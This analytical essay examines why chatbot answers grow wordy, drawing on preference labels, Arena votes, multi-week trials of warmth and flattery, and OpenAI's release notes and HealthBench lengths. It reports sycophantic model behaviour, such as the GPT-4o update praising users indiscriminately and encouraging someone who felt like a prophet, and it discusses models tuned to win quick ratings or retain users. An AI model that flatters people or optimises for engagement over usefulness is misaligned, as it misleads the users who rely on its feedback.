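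Before the launch, most of the evidence favoured the update. Its results generally looked good on OpenAI's standard sets of test prompts and in A/B tests, in which a small number of users try a new version while OpenAI tracks their thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and usage. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a reprint of a New York Times report, cites four employees who said that users preferred this version, which the company called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

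The people who tested the model by hand liked it less. Some said its behaviour felt slightly off, and some worried about the change in tone and style, but none explicitly flagged flattery. OpenAI also had no pre-launch test for flattery. It had to choose between relying on a few testers' impressions and relying on the favourable numbers, and it chose the numbers.

Complaints began that weekend. *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT’s ‘annoying’ new personality* (Nolan, 2025) describes a screenshot in which ChatGPT encouraged someone who claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet. The writer Tim Urban joked that ChatGPT's feedback on his manuscript made him feel like Mark Twain. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, so it changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the old version on Monday.

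Goldman (2025), a reporter, writes in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* that ChatGPT's praise for her outline made her feel good until she began to wonder whether it would ever tell her that her ideas were second-rate. If quick ratings differ from what users want over time, we would expect changes of mind like hers, but this is one person's account.

In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. It promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight but didn't say how it would measure that satisfaction. In the second, it promised to change how it approves launches. It said it would test for flattery, give more weight to testing by hand, add an early trial for volunteers, and let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests looked good.

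Neither explanation mentions the length of answers, so the episode supports the claim about wordiness only by analogy. It shows that a trait can score well in quick ratings and still draw enough complaints that a developer withdraws it.

It is also unclear whether anyone's opinion changed over time. The users in the A/B tests and the users who complained were probably mostly different people, and OpenAI doesn't say whether any of the testers later came to dislike the update. *Turning a big dial and constantly looking back at the audience*, by varunprajan, quotes a Times report that contrasts the A/B testers with OpenAI's "most vocal users". ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so if one percent of them hated the new version, that was five million people, but their dislike would barely change the averages from an A/B test.

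Complaints were widespread within about three days, whereas the A/B testers had used HH long enough for OpenAI to see that they came back daily. Some of the people who disliked HH may therefore have used it less than those who liked it.

But people can keep using an assistant without liking it. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* argues that choosing updates by A/B test will implicitly favour models that retain users, whether or not they do so by being helpful. Return rates are probably an especially poor guide to whether users mind wordiness, since people like Diaz, the Fast Company columnist, keep using chatbots that irritate them.

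### Llama 4 Maverick on Chatbot Arena

Another case from the same month shows how much style can help a model in quick votes. Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, an open model, and promoted its high rank on Chatbot Arena. But Meta had entered an "experimental chat version" that differed from the one it released. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the experimental version ranked second, or fifth when Arena controlled for style. The released version ranked 32nd when Arena tested it.

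Arena published more than 2,000 contests involving the experimental version of Meta's Maverick, whose answers were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customised to suit human preference. One Useful Thing's *Personality and Persuasion* describes a contest in which someone asked for a riddle with the answer 3.145. The experimental Maverick praised the challenge and wrote a chatty reply full of emoji, with a riddle that made no sense. The voter preferred this reply to the one from Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

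Anyone who tried the riddle on a friend would presumably have noticed the problem. But this is only one vote, and the blog picked it because the winning answer was so bad.

It is hard to tell how much of Maverick's success came from length. The experimental version dropped three places under style control, but the released version ranked 30 places lower. Some of the rest of the gap could come from flattery and emoji, which style control doesn't adjust for, and some from differences in quality between the two versions. Ranks also exaggerate small differences, and The Decoder points out that the models' scores were often very close.

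Arena's votes also can't show whether users would have tired of Maverick's style. The public had no chance to use the experimental version over several weeks, because Meta released a different one.

### How a trait could win every comparison and still tire people

During the GPT-4o episode, Vox writer Kelsey Piper suggested that quick ratings might have misled OpenAI. She compared the update to New Coke, the 1985 recipe that beat the original in taste tests but then angered Coca-Cola's customers. In the post that Nolan quotes, she guessed that flattering answers "probably win a side-by-side", but that users hate flattery when it is everywhere.

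The same could happen with length. A long answer looks thorough next to a short one. If every answer is long, readers can no longer use length to judge how thorough an answer is, just as Goldman could learn nothing from ChatGPT's praise when it praised everything. Readers still have to get through the text each time.

A small calculation shows what the argument requires. Suppose that some extra text in an answer gives a feeling of thoroughness worth a the first time, that this feeling shrinks by a factor r with each further answer, and that the text always costs c to read. On the nth answer, the extra text is worth

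a × r^(n−1) − c

With the invented values a = 3, r = 0.9 and c = 1, the extra text is worth 2 on the first answer, and a judge who sees only one comparison would record that value. The extra text is worth almost nothing on the 11th answer, and its value is negative from the 12th onwards. By the 29th answer, which someone who asks ten questions a day would reach on the third day, the total losses outweigh the earlier gains.

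If the feeling doesn't fade, r is 1 and the quick rating is correct. If it fades but still outweighs the effort of reading, the quick rating overstates the value of the extra text but is still right that people want it. Quick ratings therefore pick the wrong answer only if a trait's appeal falls below that effort, so evidence that it loses some appeal isn't enough.

The argument also may not apply to padding, because most people in the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues rejected the padded version straight away. It is more plausible for over-explanation, which is appealing at first because it does add something.

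### Trials that followed people for weeks

No published trial seems to have randomly assigned people to longer or shorter answers and followed them over weeks of use. Researchers have run such trials on warmth and flattery, with mixed results for Piper's idea.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to one of five versions of an open Llama model, ranging from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. Participants talked to their assigned version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers added or subtracted a fixed pattern in the model's internal activity, which let them adjust warmth in small steps without changing the underlying model.

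After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth, the lead was only 4 points. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per session as people tired of the warmth. Ratings of the cold versions rose by 0.19 points per session, which accounted for slightly more than half of the change.

Kirk and colleagues conclude that short-term preferences, like those developers typically use in training, overestimate people's long-term approval of warmth. This is the best evidence for the repeated-exposure argument. However, the warm versions were still rated higher after four weeks. A developer who trained on ratings from the final week would also have made the assistant warm, though the difference in reward between warm and less warm versions would have been smaller.

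People found the warm and cold versions about equally helpful, and this hardly changed over the month, whereas the appeal of warmth faded. The appeal of longer answers might fade too if people judge length by how pleasant an answer feels, but the trial gives little reason to expect a change if they judge it by how useful the answer is.

People also liked moderate warmth more than extreme warmth, so their ratings, many of them from early in the month, did reflect that an assistant can be too warm. The same may be true of length. If so, a developer could learn how long is too long by having people rate answers of several lengths instead of only asking which of two answers is better.

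The trial also shows why return rates can mislead. Even as the warm versions became less engaging, people reported more sadness when conversations with them ended. Across all the versions, 23 percent of participants came to want the assistant more while liking it less. Warmth increased interest in AI companionship among the people who talked to the assistant every weekday. In a parallel trial, 1,506 other people had just one conversation, and its warmth made no detectable difference to that interest a month later.

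Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested flattery more directly in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* and found no sign that people got tired of it. They assigned 1,364 US adults to a flattering, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no AI. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations about personal matters over three weeks. The flattering version affirmed people's views, but all three versions had the same instructions on tone and formatting.

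People who talked to the flattering version found it more helpful and felt better understood throughout. Their feeling of being understood also grew faster than it did with the neutral version. In a separate experiment, 500 people talked briefly to all three versions and chose the one they would most like to continue with, and 54.6 percent chose the flattering one. People therefore favored the flattering version both in the quick choice and in the ratings over three weeks, which is the opposite of what Piper's explanation predicts.

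This doesn't rule out her explanation for the April update. People may welcome affirmation when talking about a friendship but distrust it when they want feedback on a manuscript. The April version may also have flattered more heavily, and a frequent ChatGPT user could easily have 12 conversations in a day or two.

People with the flattering assistant rated it highly even though they ended up slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than people with the neutral one (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale). Ratings could similarly miss a drawback of long answers if people don't notice how much time they spend reading them. A trial of long and short answers would need to measure that time and whether people finished their tasks, as well as their satisfaction.

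A study of this question would also need to test longer and shorter answers over the same period. In *Tailored to you* (2026), which followed people through repeated sessions with a chatbot, participants found it increasingly competent and useful whichever version they had. A developer who lengthened every answer and saw satisfaction rise over a month might credit the longer answers when people were just getting used to the assistant.

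The most direct test would be to randomly assign people to get long or short answers by default for a month, with the same main points in both. At the start and end of the month, everyone would choose between a long and a short answer to their own questions. If repeated exposure turns people against length, those who got long answers should shift towards short ones more than the other group.

### Other explanations

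Even if people who complain about long answers really want shorter ones, labels may fail to show it for reasons other than repeated exposure. The labels might come from the wrong people or average over users who disagree, or the wordiness might not come from labels at all.

Arena's voters are users, and they also favour longer answers, which is hard to explain if paid raters are the only cause of wordiness. Perhaps most users do want long answers, and those who complain are a minority. But Arena's votes are also quick ratings, and some voters are presumably testing the models rather than trying to get something done. Researchers could check whether quick votes reflect what users want by asking people to vote immediately and again after using the answer, for example after running the code or cooking the recipe. If people still prefer the longer answer, they probably want it, but if many switch,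 the quick votes were misleading.

Raters and users could also have different tastes. The roughly 40 contractors who labelled answers for InstructGPT can hardly represent hundreds of millions of people. So far the evidence for a difference in taste about length is weak, since the Stack Exchange voters favoured longer answers at least as much as paid raters did. A proper comparison would give both groups the same pairs of answers and the same instructions, and have users judge answers to both their own questions and other people's. If users prefer shorter answers in both cases, their tastes differ from the raters'. If they prefer shorter answers only to their own questions, the difference comes from needing the answer, and hiring a more representative group of raters wouldn't help.

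Alternatively, the labels may be accurate but users may want different things. Fortune (2026) reported in February that 0.1 percent of ChatGPT users still used GPT-4o every day, which it estimated at about 100,000 people. Some felt newer models lacked GPT-4o's warmth. When evaluators for Surge AI, which sells human ratings to developers, compared GPT-4o with GPT-5, 48 percent preferred GPT-4o, 43 percent preferred GPT-5 and the rest called it a tie.

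RLHF could exaggerate even a split that narrow, as in the earlier example of long and short answers. Many users could then get the style they like less, even though the labels were accurate. After the flattery episode, OpenAI similarly wrote that one default couldn't suit all of its 500 million weekly users.

To tell whether users simply differ in the length they prefer or grow tired of long answers, researchers would have to follow the same people over time. If people who complain about length have grown tired of it, many of them would have picked the long answer on their first day, whereas they would have picked the short one if users simply differ. OpenAI collects side-by-side choices from users, so it may already have the records to check this, at least for people who complained in the app.

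Wordiness might also come from written instructions. During the GPT-4o episode, people suspected a line in ChatGPT's system prompt that told the model to match the user's "vibe". Simon Willison (2025), a developer who writes about AI, notes that OpenAI later said this line wasn't the cause, and that the new system prompt was only a stopgap until the old model was back. Running the same model with and without its system prompt would show whether the prompt affects length. YapBench tested models only without a system prompt and found surplus text from every one, so system prompts can't be the whole explanation. The instructions that developers give to raters are harder to test, because someone would have to collect labels on the same pairs of answers under two different sets of instructions.

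Finally, a model may be wordy because it learned to write from a wordy model. OpenAI says that, before reinforcement learning, it trains its models on ideal answers written by people or by existing models. If those answers are padded, the new model will probably pad too, whatever raters prefer. A developer could check by measuring the length of answers just before and just after reinforcement learning. In the experiments by Singhal and colleagues, answers got longer during RLHF, so imitation can't explain that growth, but those experiments used small models from 2023. If a current model is already wordy before reinforcement learning and gets no wordier during it, its own preference labels aren't the cause. Labels could still be the original cause if they made the older model wordy, so the developer would also have to check how that model was trained.

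## What happened when developers shortened the default answer?

OpenAI has spent much of the time since early 2025 trying to make ChatGPT less wordy. The results bear on the dispute over preference labels. Cutting the extra text should do some damage if raters chose longer answers because they were better, but not if most of that text is padding.

OpenAI uses its release notes to announce changes to the default answer, which is what people get if they haven't changed any settings. The notes describe what OpenAI intended but contain no word counts. In August 2024, OpenAI wrote there that it couldn't yet say exactly how an updated GPT-4o differed from the old one, only that users tended to prefer it.

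### What OpenAI changed, and why

| Date | Model | Change to the default answer | Reason OpenAI gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 March 2025 | GPT-4o | Slightly more concise, with fewer emoji and simpler formatting | Easier to read, less cluttered |
| 6 June 2025 | o4-mini | Withdrawal of a version meant to "improve the length" of answers | A rise in content flags |
| 10 February 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant | Most important information first, more often, in advice and how-to answers | Clearer, more relevant answers |
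| 3 March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer unnecessary caveats and dead ends | They interrupt the conversation; user feedback |
| 16 March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer teasers at the end of answers | Better tone in follow-ups |
| 28 May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | Fewer overly long or bullet-heavy answers | Easier to read, more natural |
| 6 August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | More direct answers, tighter formatting, less extra detail | Extra detail doesn't always help |

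Most of these reasons concern how pleasant an answer is to read. OpenAI cites feedback from users in general only for the update of 3 March. The GPT-4o change relied on early testers and partly reversed an earlier change. In January 2025, OpenAI had made GPT-4o use emoji more enthusiastically and asked users what they thought. Two months later, it cut back on emoji and wrote that it was curious whether users would find the new answers clearer too.

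OpenAI withdrew the o4-mini version in less than a week and restored the old one. Its automated monitoring had picked up more content flags, which usually mark text that may break a developer's rules. OpenAI didn't explain what set off the flags or say whether the new answers were longer or shorter. But a change aimed at length apparently altered something else about the answers. A developer who wants shorter answers usually has to train the model further and then check what else changed.

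On 3 March 2026, OpenAI cut unnecessary caveats. It also cut "overly declarative phrasing", which sounds close to the opposite fault. It wrote that problems of tone and relevance don't always show up in benchmarks, although they affect whether ChatGPT feels helpful or frustrating. So OpenAI's tests had missed something that users minded. Its preference labels may still have captured it, since the caveats may have come from safety training or written instructions.

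Thirteen days later OpenAI targeted teasers, closing lines that hint at more to come without giving it. Its examples include "You'll never believe…" and a plain "If you want…". Some answers still end with offers to do more, including GPT-5.6 Sol's answer about cycling to the beach. Clubic's *ChatGPT passe à GPT-6.2* reports that GPT-6.2, which OpenAI began rolling out to ChatGPT's paying users in November 2026, should be better at spotting when to propose a follow-up, such as an alert when a price drops. The answer itself couldn't have contained such an alert, but someone who only wanted a yes or no still has to read the offer.

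OpenAI needed two attempts to shorten GPT-5.5 Instant's answers. When it released the model on 5 May 2026, it promised "tighter and more to-the-point" answers (MacRumors, *ChatGPT Is Smarter, More Accurate, and Less Obsessed With Emojis After Upgrade*, 2026). On 28 May, it updated the model to give fewer overly long answers.

### Did the answers get shorter?

OpenAI publishes answer lengths for HealthBench, the health test whose scores it adjusts for length. The August system card gives them for four models. A Chinese report, 华尔街见闻's *GPT-6今起免费用，拒答变少，话变多了* (roughly, "GPT-6 is free from today, with fewer refusals and more talk", 2026), adds lengths for the October models on questions from clinicians. Infobae (2026), an Argentine news site, gives two more lengths for GPT-6 Luna, the model on ChatGPT's free plan.

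| Model | Main HealthBench test (characters) | HealthBench Professional (characters) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 1,724 | 2,285 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 1,922 | 2,775 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | 1,514 | 2,894 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, August | 1,567 | 2,920 |
| GPT-6 Sol, 7 October | – | 4,360 |
| GPT-6 Luna, 7 October | 3,361 (probably) | 5,289 |
| GPT-6 Luna, 29 October | 2,970 (probably) | – |

Infobae doesn't say which test the two lengths it reports come from. They most likely come from the main test, because Infobae gives the scores on that test in the next sentence. They can't come from HealthBench Professional, where the same version of Luna averaged 5,289 characters.

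GPT-5.5 Instant wrote 11 percent more than GPT-5.3 Instant on the main test and 21 percent more for clinicians, although it was supposed to be tighter. OpenAI took its comparison figures from the latest version of each older model, so these answers probably date from after the May update as well. GPT-5.5 Instant might still be tighter in everyday chat, which health questions don't represent. An answer with fewer bullets and emoji can also feel tighter at the same length. Even so, a developer's announcement of shorter answers is weak evidence that the model writes less.

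The August models wrote less on the main test, by 21 percent for Sol and 18 percent for Luna, but slightly more for clinicians. This fits OpenAI's description of Sol as a model that adapts its level of detail to the question. Sol's answers to clinicians were 1.9 times as long as its answers on the main test, compared with about 1.3 times for GPT-5.3 Instant. If OpenAI had just trained the model to write less, its answers to clinicians should have become shorter too.

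Then, on 7 October, GPT-6 reversed the cut. GPT-6 Luna's answers on what is probably the main test were more than twice as long as the August Luna's, and GPT-6 Sol's answers to clinicians were 50% longer than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had released versions of both GPT-6 models for coding and office work. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-6 Sol and Luna arrive with 50% lower API prices* (2026), those versions gave slightly shorter answers in technical conversations, with less jargon and fewer low-value details.

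It isn't clear why the chat versions wrote so much more. They can start answering while they are still reasoning and add what they find later, which might lengthen an answer. The way developers score answers might be another cause. If OpenAI also trains its models against checklists like HealthBench's, which favour longer answers, the training would encourage longer answers even if no human rater preferred them.

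OpenAI shortened GPT-5.6's answers in August, but by October it had a much wordier model in ChatGPT. Something in how it builds new models seems to bring the length back. Preference labels are an obvious possible cause, but the pattern would look the same if checklists were responsible.

### GPT-5.6 Sol was shorter and more accurate

The August release shows that a model can write less and still make fewer mistakes. OpenAI tested the new models on three sets of prompts: ordinary ChatGPT questions that depend heavily on facts, conversations in which users had flagged an error by an earlier model, and hard medical, legal and financial questions. Another model with web access checked the answers. For each set, OpenAI measured the share of claims that were wrong and the share of answers with at least one wrong claim.

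Sol's error rates were roughly 60 percent lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's on all three sets. Luna's were more than 60 percent lower on the medical, legal and financial questions and about 30 percent lower on the other two sets. OpenAI picked prompts on which models tend to fail, so its results don't show how often either model makes errors in normal use.

Some of this improvement could come from length alone, because an answer that makes fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong. If each claim is wrong with probability e, independently of the others, then the share of answers with at least one error among n claims is

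1 − (1 − e)^n

Suppose e, the chance that a claim is wrong, is 2 percent. Then 33 percent of answers with 20 claims contain an error, compared with 28 percent of answers with 16 claims. So making answers a fifth shorter, about as much as Sol did on the main health test, would reduce the share with an error by about a sixth. In its announcement, OpenAI reported a 68 percent reduction for Sol on medical, legal and financial prompts. To achieve that through length alone, Sol would have to cut an answer with 20 claims to five or six.

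So most of Sol's gain comes from its being a better model. OpenAI credits Sol's better use of the sources it finds. Sol is also a reasoning model, so it can work through a problem before writing the answer, then leave out the working and still get the answer right. For an older model that reasons only in the text it shows the user, cutting the explanation may also cut steps it needed.

None of this shows that brevity had no downside. A version of Sol that wrote as much as GPT-5.5 Instant might have scored even higher on the raw health tests, but OpenAI hasn't published results for one.

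### The GPT-6 Luna update of 29 October

OpenAI's next cut is closer to a fair comparison, because the company changed GPT-6 Luna only three weeks after adding it to ChatGPT. According to Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?*, OpenAI wanted the model to give more concise answers with less "excessively flattering" language. The change applied to people using the free plan, the cheaper Go plan, or ChatGPT without logging in. Plus and Pro subscribers kept their main model and would get the updated Luna only after using up their messages.

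OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists an addendum to Luna's system card for this update, and Infobae reports its contents. Answers became 12 percent shorter, falling from 3,361 characters to 2,970, and scores on all four health tests also fell. The August scores in this table are for GPT-5.6 Luna, and all the scores use OpenAI's adjustment for length.

| Test | August | 7 October | 29 October |
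|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 53.3 | 50.4 | 48.2 |
| HealthBench Hard | 28.7 | 27.2 | 22.8 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 94.8 | 95.0 | 93.3 |
| HealthBench Professional | 44.1 | 48.2 | 47.4 |

The adjustment makes the loss on the main test look smaller than it was. If OpenAI still used its August rate of 2.99 points per 500 characters, the cut of 391 characters added 2.3 points to Luna's adjusted score. That score still fell by 2.2 points, so the raw score must have fallen by about 4.5, from roughly 58.5 to 54.0.

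That rate is also OpenAI's estimate of how much scores on this test normally rise with length, so cutting 391 characters should lower the score by about 2.3 points. Luna's score fell by about twice that, so the shorter length accounts for roughly half of the fall and the rest has some other cause.

Luna's score on HealthBench Consensus fell by 1.7 points, and length explains very little of that. On this benchmark, 500 characters account for only 0.20 points, so a cut of similar size would lower the score by less than 0.2. The drop is small, but it put the new Luna below every model OpenAI compared in August, all of which scored between 94.6 and 95.5.

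Users had about 60 fewer words to read per answer. Whether that justified losing 4.5 raw points depends on which criteria the answers stopped meeting. The total score doesn't show whether they dropped a warning about dangerous symptoms or a remark about sleeping well. The update also brought answers only slightly closer to the length free users saw in August. At 2,970 characters, the new answers were still nearly twice as long as GPT-5.6 Luna's.

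The addendum also includes factual error rates, which rose on all six of OpenAI's measures but stayed below GPT-5.6 Luna's. Infobae points out that OpenAI shows them only in a chart, with no figures in the text. That makes it hard to judge how large the increase was, or whether chance could account for some of it. The six measures are probably the two error rates on each of the three sets of prompts from August. If so, each pair comes from the same answers, and the six increases are weaker evidence than six independent results would be.

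If those are the six measures, they rule out the possibility that the error rate rose only because the new Luna left out correct claims. In an answer with 20 claims, one of them wrong, the error rate is 5 percent. Cutting four correct but needless claims raises it to 6.25 percent, although the model has made no new mistake. But cutting whole claims can't raise the share of answers containing an error, because it never puts a mistake into an answer that had none. That share rose too, so unless chance explains the rise, the new Luna was also getting things wrong that the old one got right.

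Less flattery is a poor explanation for the extra errors, because a model that is less eager to please should agree with fewer false statements. It is a better explanation for Luna's fall from 51.73 to 48.68 on MentalHealthBench, OpenAI's test of how models respond in mental health situations. An assistant that has learned to cut praise and encouragement may also offer less comfort to someone who needs it. The new version's standard error was about 0.97, and if the old version's was similar, chance would produce a gap this large only about one time in 40. However, neither Infobae nor OpenAI links the lower score to reduced flattery, and shorter answers alone could have caused it.

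OpenAI may have shortened answers partly to save money, though it didn't give cost as a reason. Shorter answers cost less to generate, and OpenAI had been offering free users unlimited text chats since August. A developer could want those savings even if users were indifferent to length, so the cut doesn't prove that OpenAI's data showed free users wanted less text.

### How cutting words can add mistakes

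Suppose someone asks how long to soak dried kidney beans before putting them in a slow cooker. "Overnight" answers the question, but following it could make the person ill, because soaking doesn't destroy the toxin in raw kidney beans and a slow cooker may not get hot enough to destroy it. A good answer also tells them to boil the soaked beans hard for at least ten minutes before slow cooking them.

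The question rests on the false premise that soaking is enough, and the shortest reply leaves it uncorrected. Correcting it takes a sentence the user didn't ask for, and a model that has learned to drop unrequested material may drop that sentence along with the padding. A grader who checked only whether "overnight" was a reasonable soaking time would find nothing wrong.

An assistant can sometimes correct a false premise in a short answer. Saying that Hillary Clinton didn't go to jail takes fewer words than most replies that accept the premise and explain why she did. The correction needs more space when the person has some reason to believe the premise, because a bare "no" gives them nothing to weigh against what they read elsewhere. An assistant that must be brief then has three poor choices: accept the premise, contradict it without an argument, or ignore the request for brevity.

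OpenAI seems to have had this in mind with GPT-5.6 Sol. It presented the more focused answers alongside a promise that Sol would offer a correction "when simply agreeing wouldn't be useful". If the training behind that promise worked, it would help explain how Sol could write less and be more accurate. But this is a guess, because the tests don't isolate questions with false premises.

Shortening an answer can also introduce errors by removing qualifiers. The sentence "Nearly all wild penguins live in the southern hemisphere" is true, but it becomes false without "nearly all", because a few Galápagos penguins live just north of the equator. Deleting the whole claim would not create an error. Someone trimming an answer quickly can mistake words such as "nearly", "usually" and "in adults" for hedging, and a training process that rewards trimming can remove them too.

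A shorter answer also gives the reader less to check, as when the assistant estimates the number of piano tuners in Chicago without showing the steps behind it. Omitting those steps from the answer wouldn't change the assistant's error rate, so none of OpenAI's six measures would show the difference, but users would miss more of the errors.

These mechanisms suggest that shortening answers does the most damage on hard questions. Luna's scores fit this loosely. Its largest fall, 4.4 points, was on HealthBench Hard, but it fell only 0.8 points on HealthBench Professional, even though clinicians' questions are not easy. Clinicians may need fewer warnings and explanations than the public, or the much longer answers that Luna gave them may have contained more that could be cut without harm.

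### Separating length from everything else

If shorter answers were generally less accurate, or generally more so, changes in length and errors should move together across releases. They don't.

| Change of model | Length of health answers | Factual errors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant to GPT-5.5 Instant | 11% longer | Fewer, according to OpenAI |
| GPT-5.5 Instant to GPT-5.6 Sol | 21% shorter | Fewer |
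| GPT-5.6 Luna to GPT-6 Luna (7 October) | 114% longer | Fewer on nearly every measure |
| GPT-6 Luna (7 October) to GPT-6 Luna (29 October) | 12% shorter | More on every measure |

The first three rows compare different models, and newer models usually make fewer mistakes whatever the length of their answers. That improvement could easily hide a small effect of brevity on accuracy, good or bad. The last row is the most informative because the model is nominally the same and the errors go up. But OpenAI changed the flattery as well as the length, and it hasn't described the training. Any further training can damage abilities it wasn't aimed at, as the o4-mini episode may have shown. If a side effect like that made Luna less accurate, OpenAI could have shortened the answers without adding errors.

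OpenAI based its length adjustment on runs at different verbosity settings. These runs come closer to isolating the effect of length because they compare each model with itself on the same questions. But HealthBench scores measure how many criteria an answer meets, and an answer can miss a criterion without containing an error.

A cleaner test would compare three versions of one model. One would have only the usual training, and the other two would get equal amounts of extra training, one aimed at shorter answers and the other at something unrelated, such as spelling. If the model trained for shorter answers made more errors than the one trained on the unrelated task, the cause would be the shorter length rather than retraining itself. Judges would then have to sort the lost text into padding, useful explanation and necessary correction, because removing padding and removing corrections could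 reduce the character count equally. OpenAI has the models and prompts to run this test.

There is little evidence of what users thought of the changes. The release notes give no figures on whether people preferred the shorter answers. According to Mixed, a site specialising in AI that Infobae cites, OpenAI offered no sample conversations or comparisons to show that the October update had reduced flattery.

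The most recent complaints are hard to interpret. When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-5.6 in December 2026, some users were upset. TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model’s demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* (2026) quotes one on Reddit who called GPT-6 "horrendous with its over-summarizations". This could mean that GPT-6 writes too little, although GPT-6 Sol wrote 50% more than GPT-5.6 Sol on clinicians' questions. The user may work on something other than health, and GPT-6 may be terser there. The user may also mean that GPT-6 leaves out nuance, which it could do at any length, or that it keeps adding summaries, which would make this a complaint about padding.

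Clubic reports that GPT-6.2, the replacement, follows complicated instructions better than GPT-6 but is less likely to depart from OpenAI's default behaviour when a user has a legitimate reason to ask. The success rate on tests of this fell from 60.6 to 48.6 percent. For example, when asked to argue one side of a controversial question, GPT-6.2 is more likely to add the other side's case. A user who wanted a one-sided draft for a debate would then have to delete those paragraphs. Making answers shorter in general wouldn't solve this, because the model adds the other side as part of its default behaviour.

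OpenAI has meanwhile become less specific about the default style. Tom's Guide reports that the new version of OpenAI's Model Spec, published in October 2026, removed most of the detailed instructions on style. Tone should now adapt to each person's preferences. That makes sense if users differ as much as their complaints suggest, but the model then has to infer what each person prefers, and with a first-time user it has only the question to infer from.

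## Do concision settings give users what they ask for?

When a developer changes the default length of answers, it changes for everyone, including people who liked the old length. A setting lets each person choose. The user on OpenAI's forum who was tired of typing "briefly" wanted something like this. Assistants now have several such settings, but some make answers shorter without making them more concise.

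### Written requests, preset styles and token limits

The simplest control is a written request. OpenAI's help page *Controlling the length of OpenAI model responses* suggests asking for exactly five options or a 50-word summary, or showing the model examples of the right length. Custom instructions save the user from repeating the request, but an instruction meant to shorten answers to trivia questions will also apply when the user asks about mixing two medicines, which may need a longer answer.

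Preset styles are instructions that the developer has already written. Claude has one called Concise, and ChatGPT lets people choose a base style and then adjust characteristics such as warmth. Picking a style is quicker than writing an instruction, but it can change several things at once. Someone who wants shorter answers may not want a colder tone, and many of the people who complained about GPT-5 when it replaced GPT-4o felt that its answers were both shorter and colder.

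A token limit is much cruder, because the model stops when it reaches the maximum the developer has set, even in the middle of a sentence. GPT-5.6 Sol's answer about cycling to Ocean Beach was 70 words long. If a limit had stopped GPT-5.5 Instant's answer at the same length, the rider would have got the verdict, the rain forecast, the wind, an explanation of something obvious, and the first few words about temperature, but not the advice to bring a windbreaker, which came 140 words in. Because a limit removes whatever comes last, it is a bad remedy for answers that leave the main point until late.

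A token limit can even remove the whole answer, because many newer models write hidden reasoning first and the limit applies to that too. One of the help page's examples sets a limit of 120 tokens for a summary of about 80 words, which takes roughly 100 tokens. A model that reasoned for more than a sentence or two would run out before it finished the summary.

Developers can also make some models stop writing at a particular string. OpenAI's example is "6.", which ends a numbered list after five items but would presumably also cut off an answer at "6.5 percent". There is no setting for minimum length, so developers who want longer answers have to ask for them in the prompt.

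### The verbosity parameter

In August 2025, OpenAI added another kind of control, a verbosity parameter that steers the default length of the model's answers and can be set to low, medium or high (*Introducing GPT‑5 for developers*, 2025). The parameter is part of the API, which developers use to build products on OpenAI's models, so an app's developer chooses the setting for its users. A written request takes priority over the setting, so someone who asks for a five-paragraph essay should get five paragraphs at every level, though the paragraphs may be longer or shorter.

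OpenAI has published three small demonstrations. In two of them, from its developer guide *GPT-5 New Params and Tools*, the smaller GPT-5 mini wrote a poem about a boy and his first dog and a program that sorts a million random numbers. In the third, from the launch post, GPT-5 explained why the sky is blue.

| Task | Measure | Low | Medium (default) | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poem | Output tokens | 560 | 849 | 1,288 |
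| Poem | Words (approximate) | 190 | 425 | 740 |
| Sorting program | Output tokens | 575 | 943 | 2,381 |
| Why the sky is blue | Words (approximate) | 87 | 95 | 267 |

When the verbosity setting went from low to high, the token count for the poem rose by a factor of 2.3, but the poem became nearly four times as long, probably because the token counts include hidden reasoning. If a word of verse takes about 1.25 tokens, the shortest poem accounts for about 240 of its 560 tokens. Subtracting the verse in this way leaves between 300 and 400 tokens for each of the three poems. So the setting seems to have changed the length of the poem while hardly affecting how much the model reasoned.

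A separate setting, reasoning effort, controls how much hidden text the model writes before it answers. A developer can combine low verbosity with high effort to get a short answer after a lot of reasoning. Lowering the effort mainly saves time and hidden tokens, and it can make the answer worse. OpenAI found that raising GPT-5's effort above low improved its score on a chart interpretation test by quite a few points, but helped little when the model only had to find something in a long document.

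On the question about the sky, the low-verbosity answer was only about eight words shorter than the medium one. The most visible change was that a bulleted list became part of a paragraph. About half of the low-verbosity answer explains why the sky isn't violet and why sunsets are red, which the user didn't ask about. The sentence about violet is defensible, since someone who has just learned that air scatters short wavelengths most might well wonder about it. At high verbosity, GPT-5 also discussed polarised sunglasses and the colour of the sky on Mars.

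The prompt asked only for a program that sorts, but the shortest program also times the sort and prints the first and last ten numbers. YapBench, which counts every character beyond a minimal answer, would find a surplus in both of these low-verbosity answers. The setting gives people less detail than usual, but still includes some they didn't ask for.

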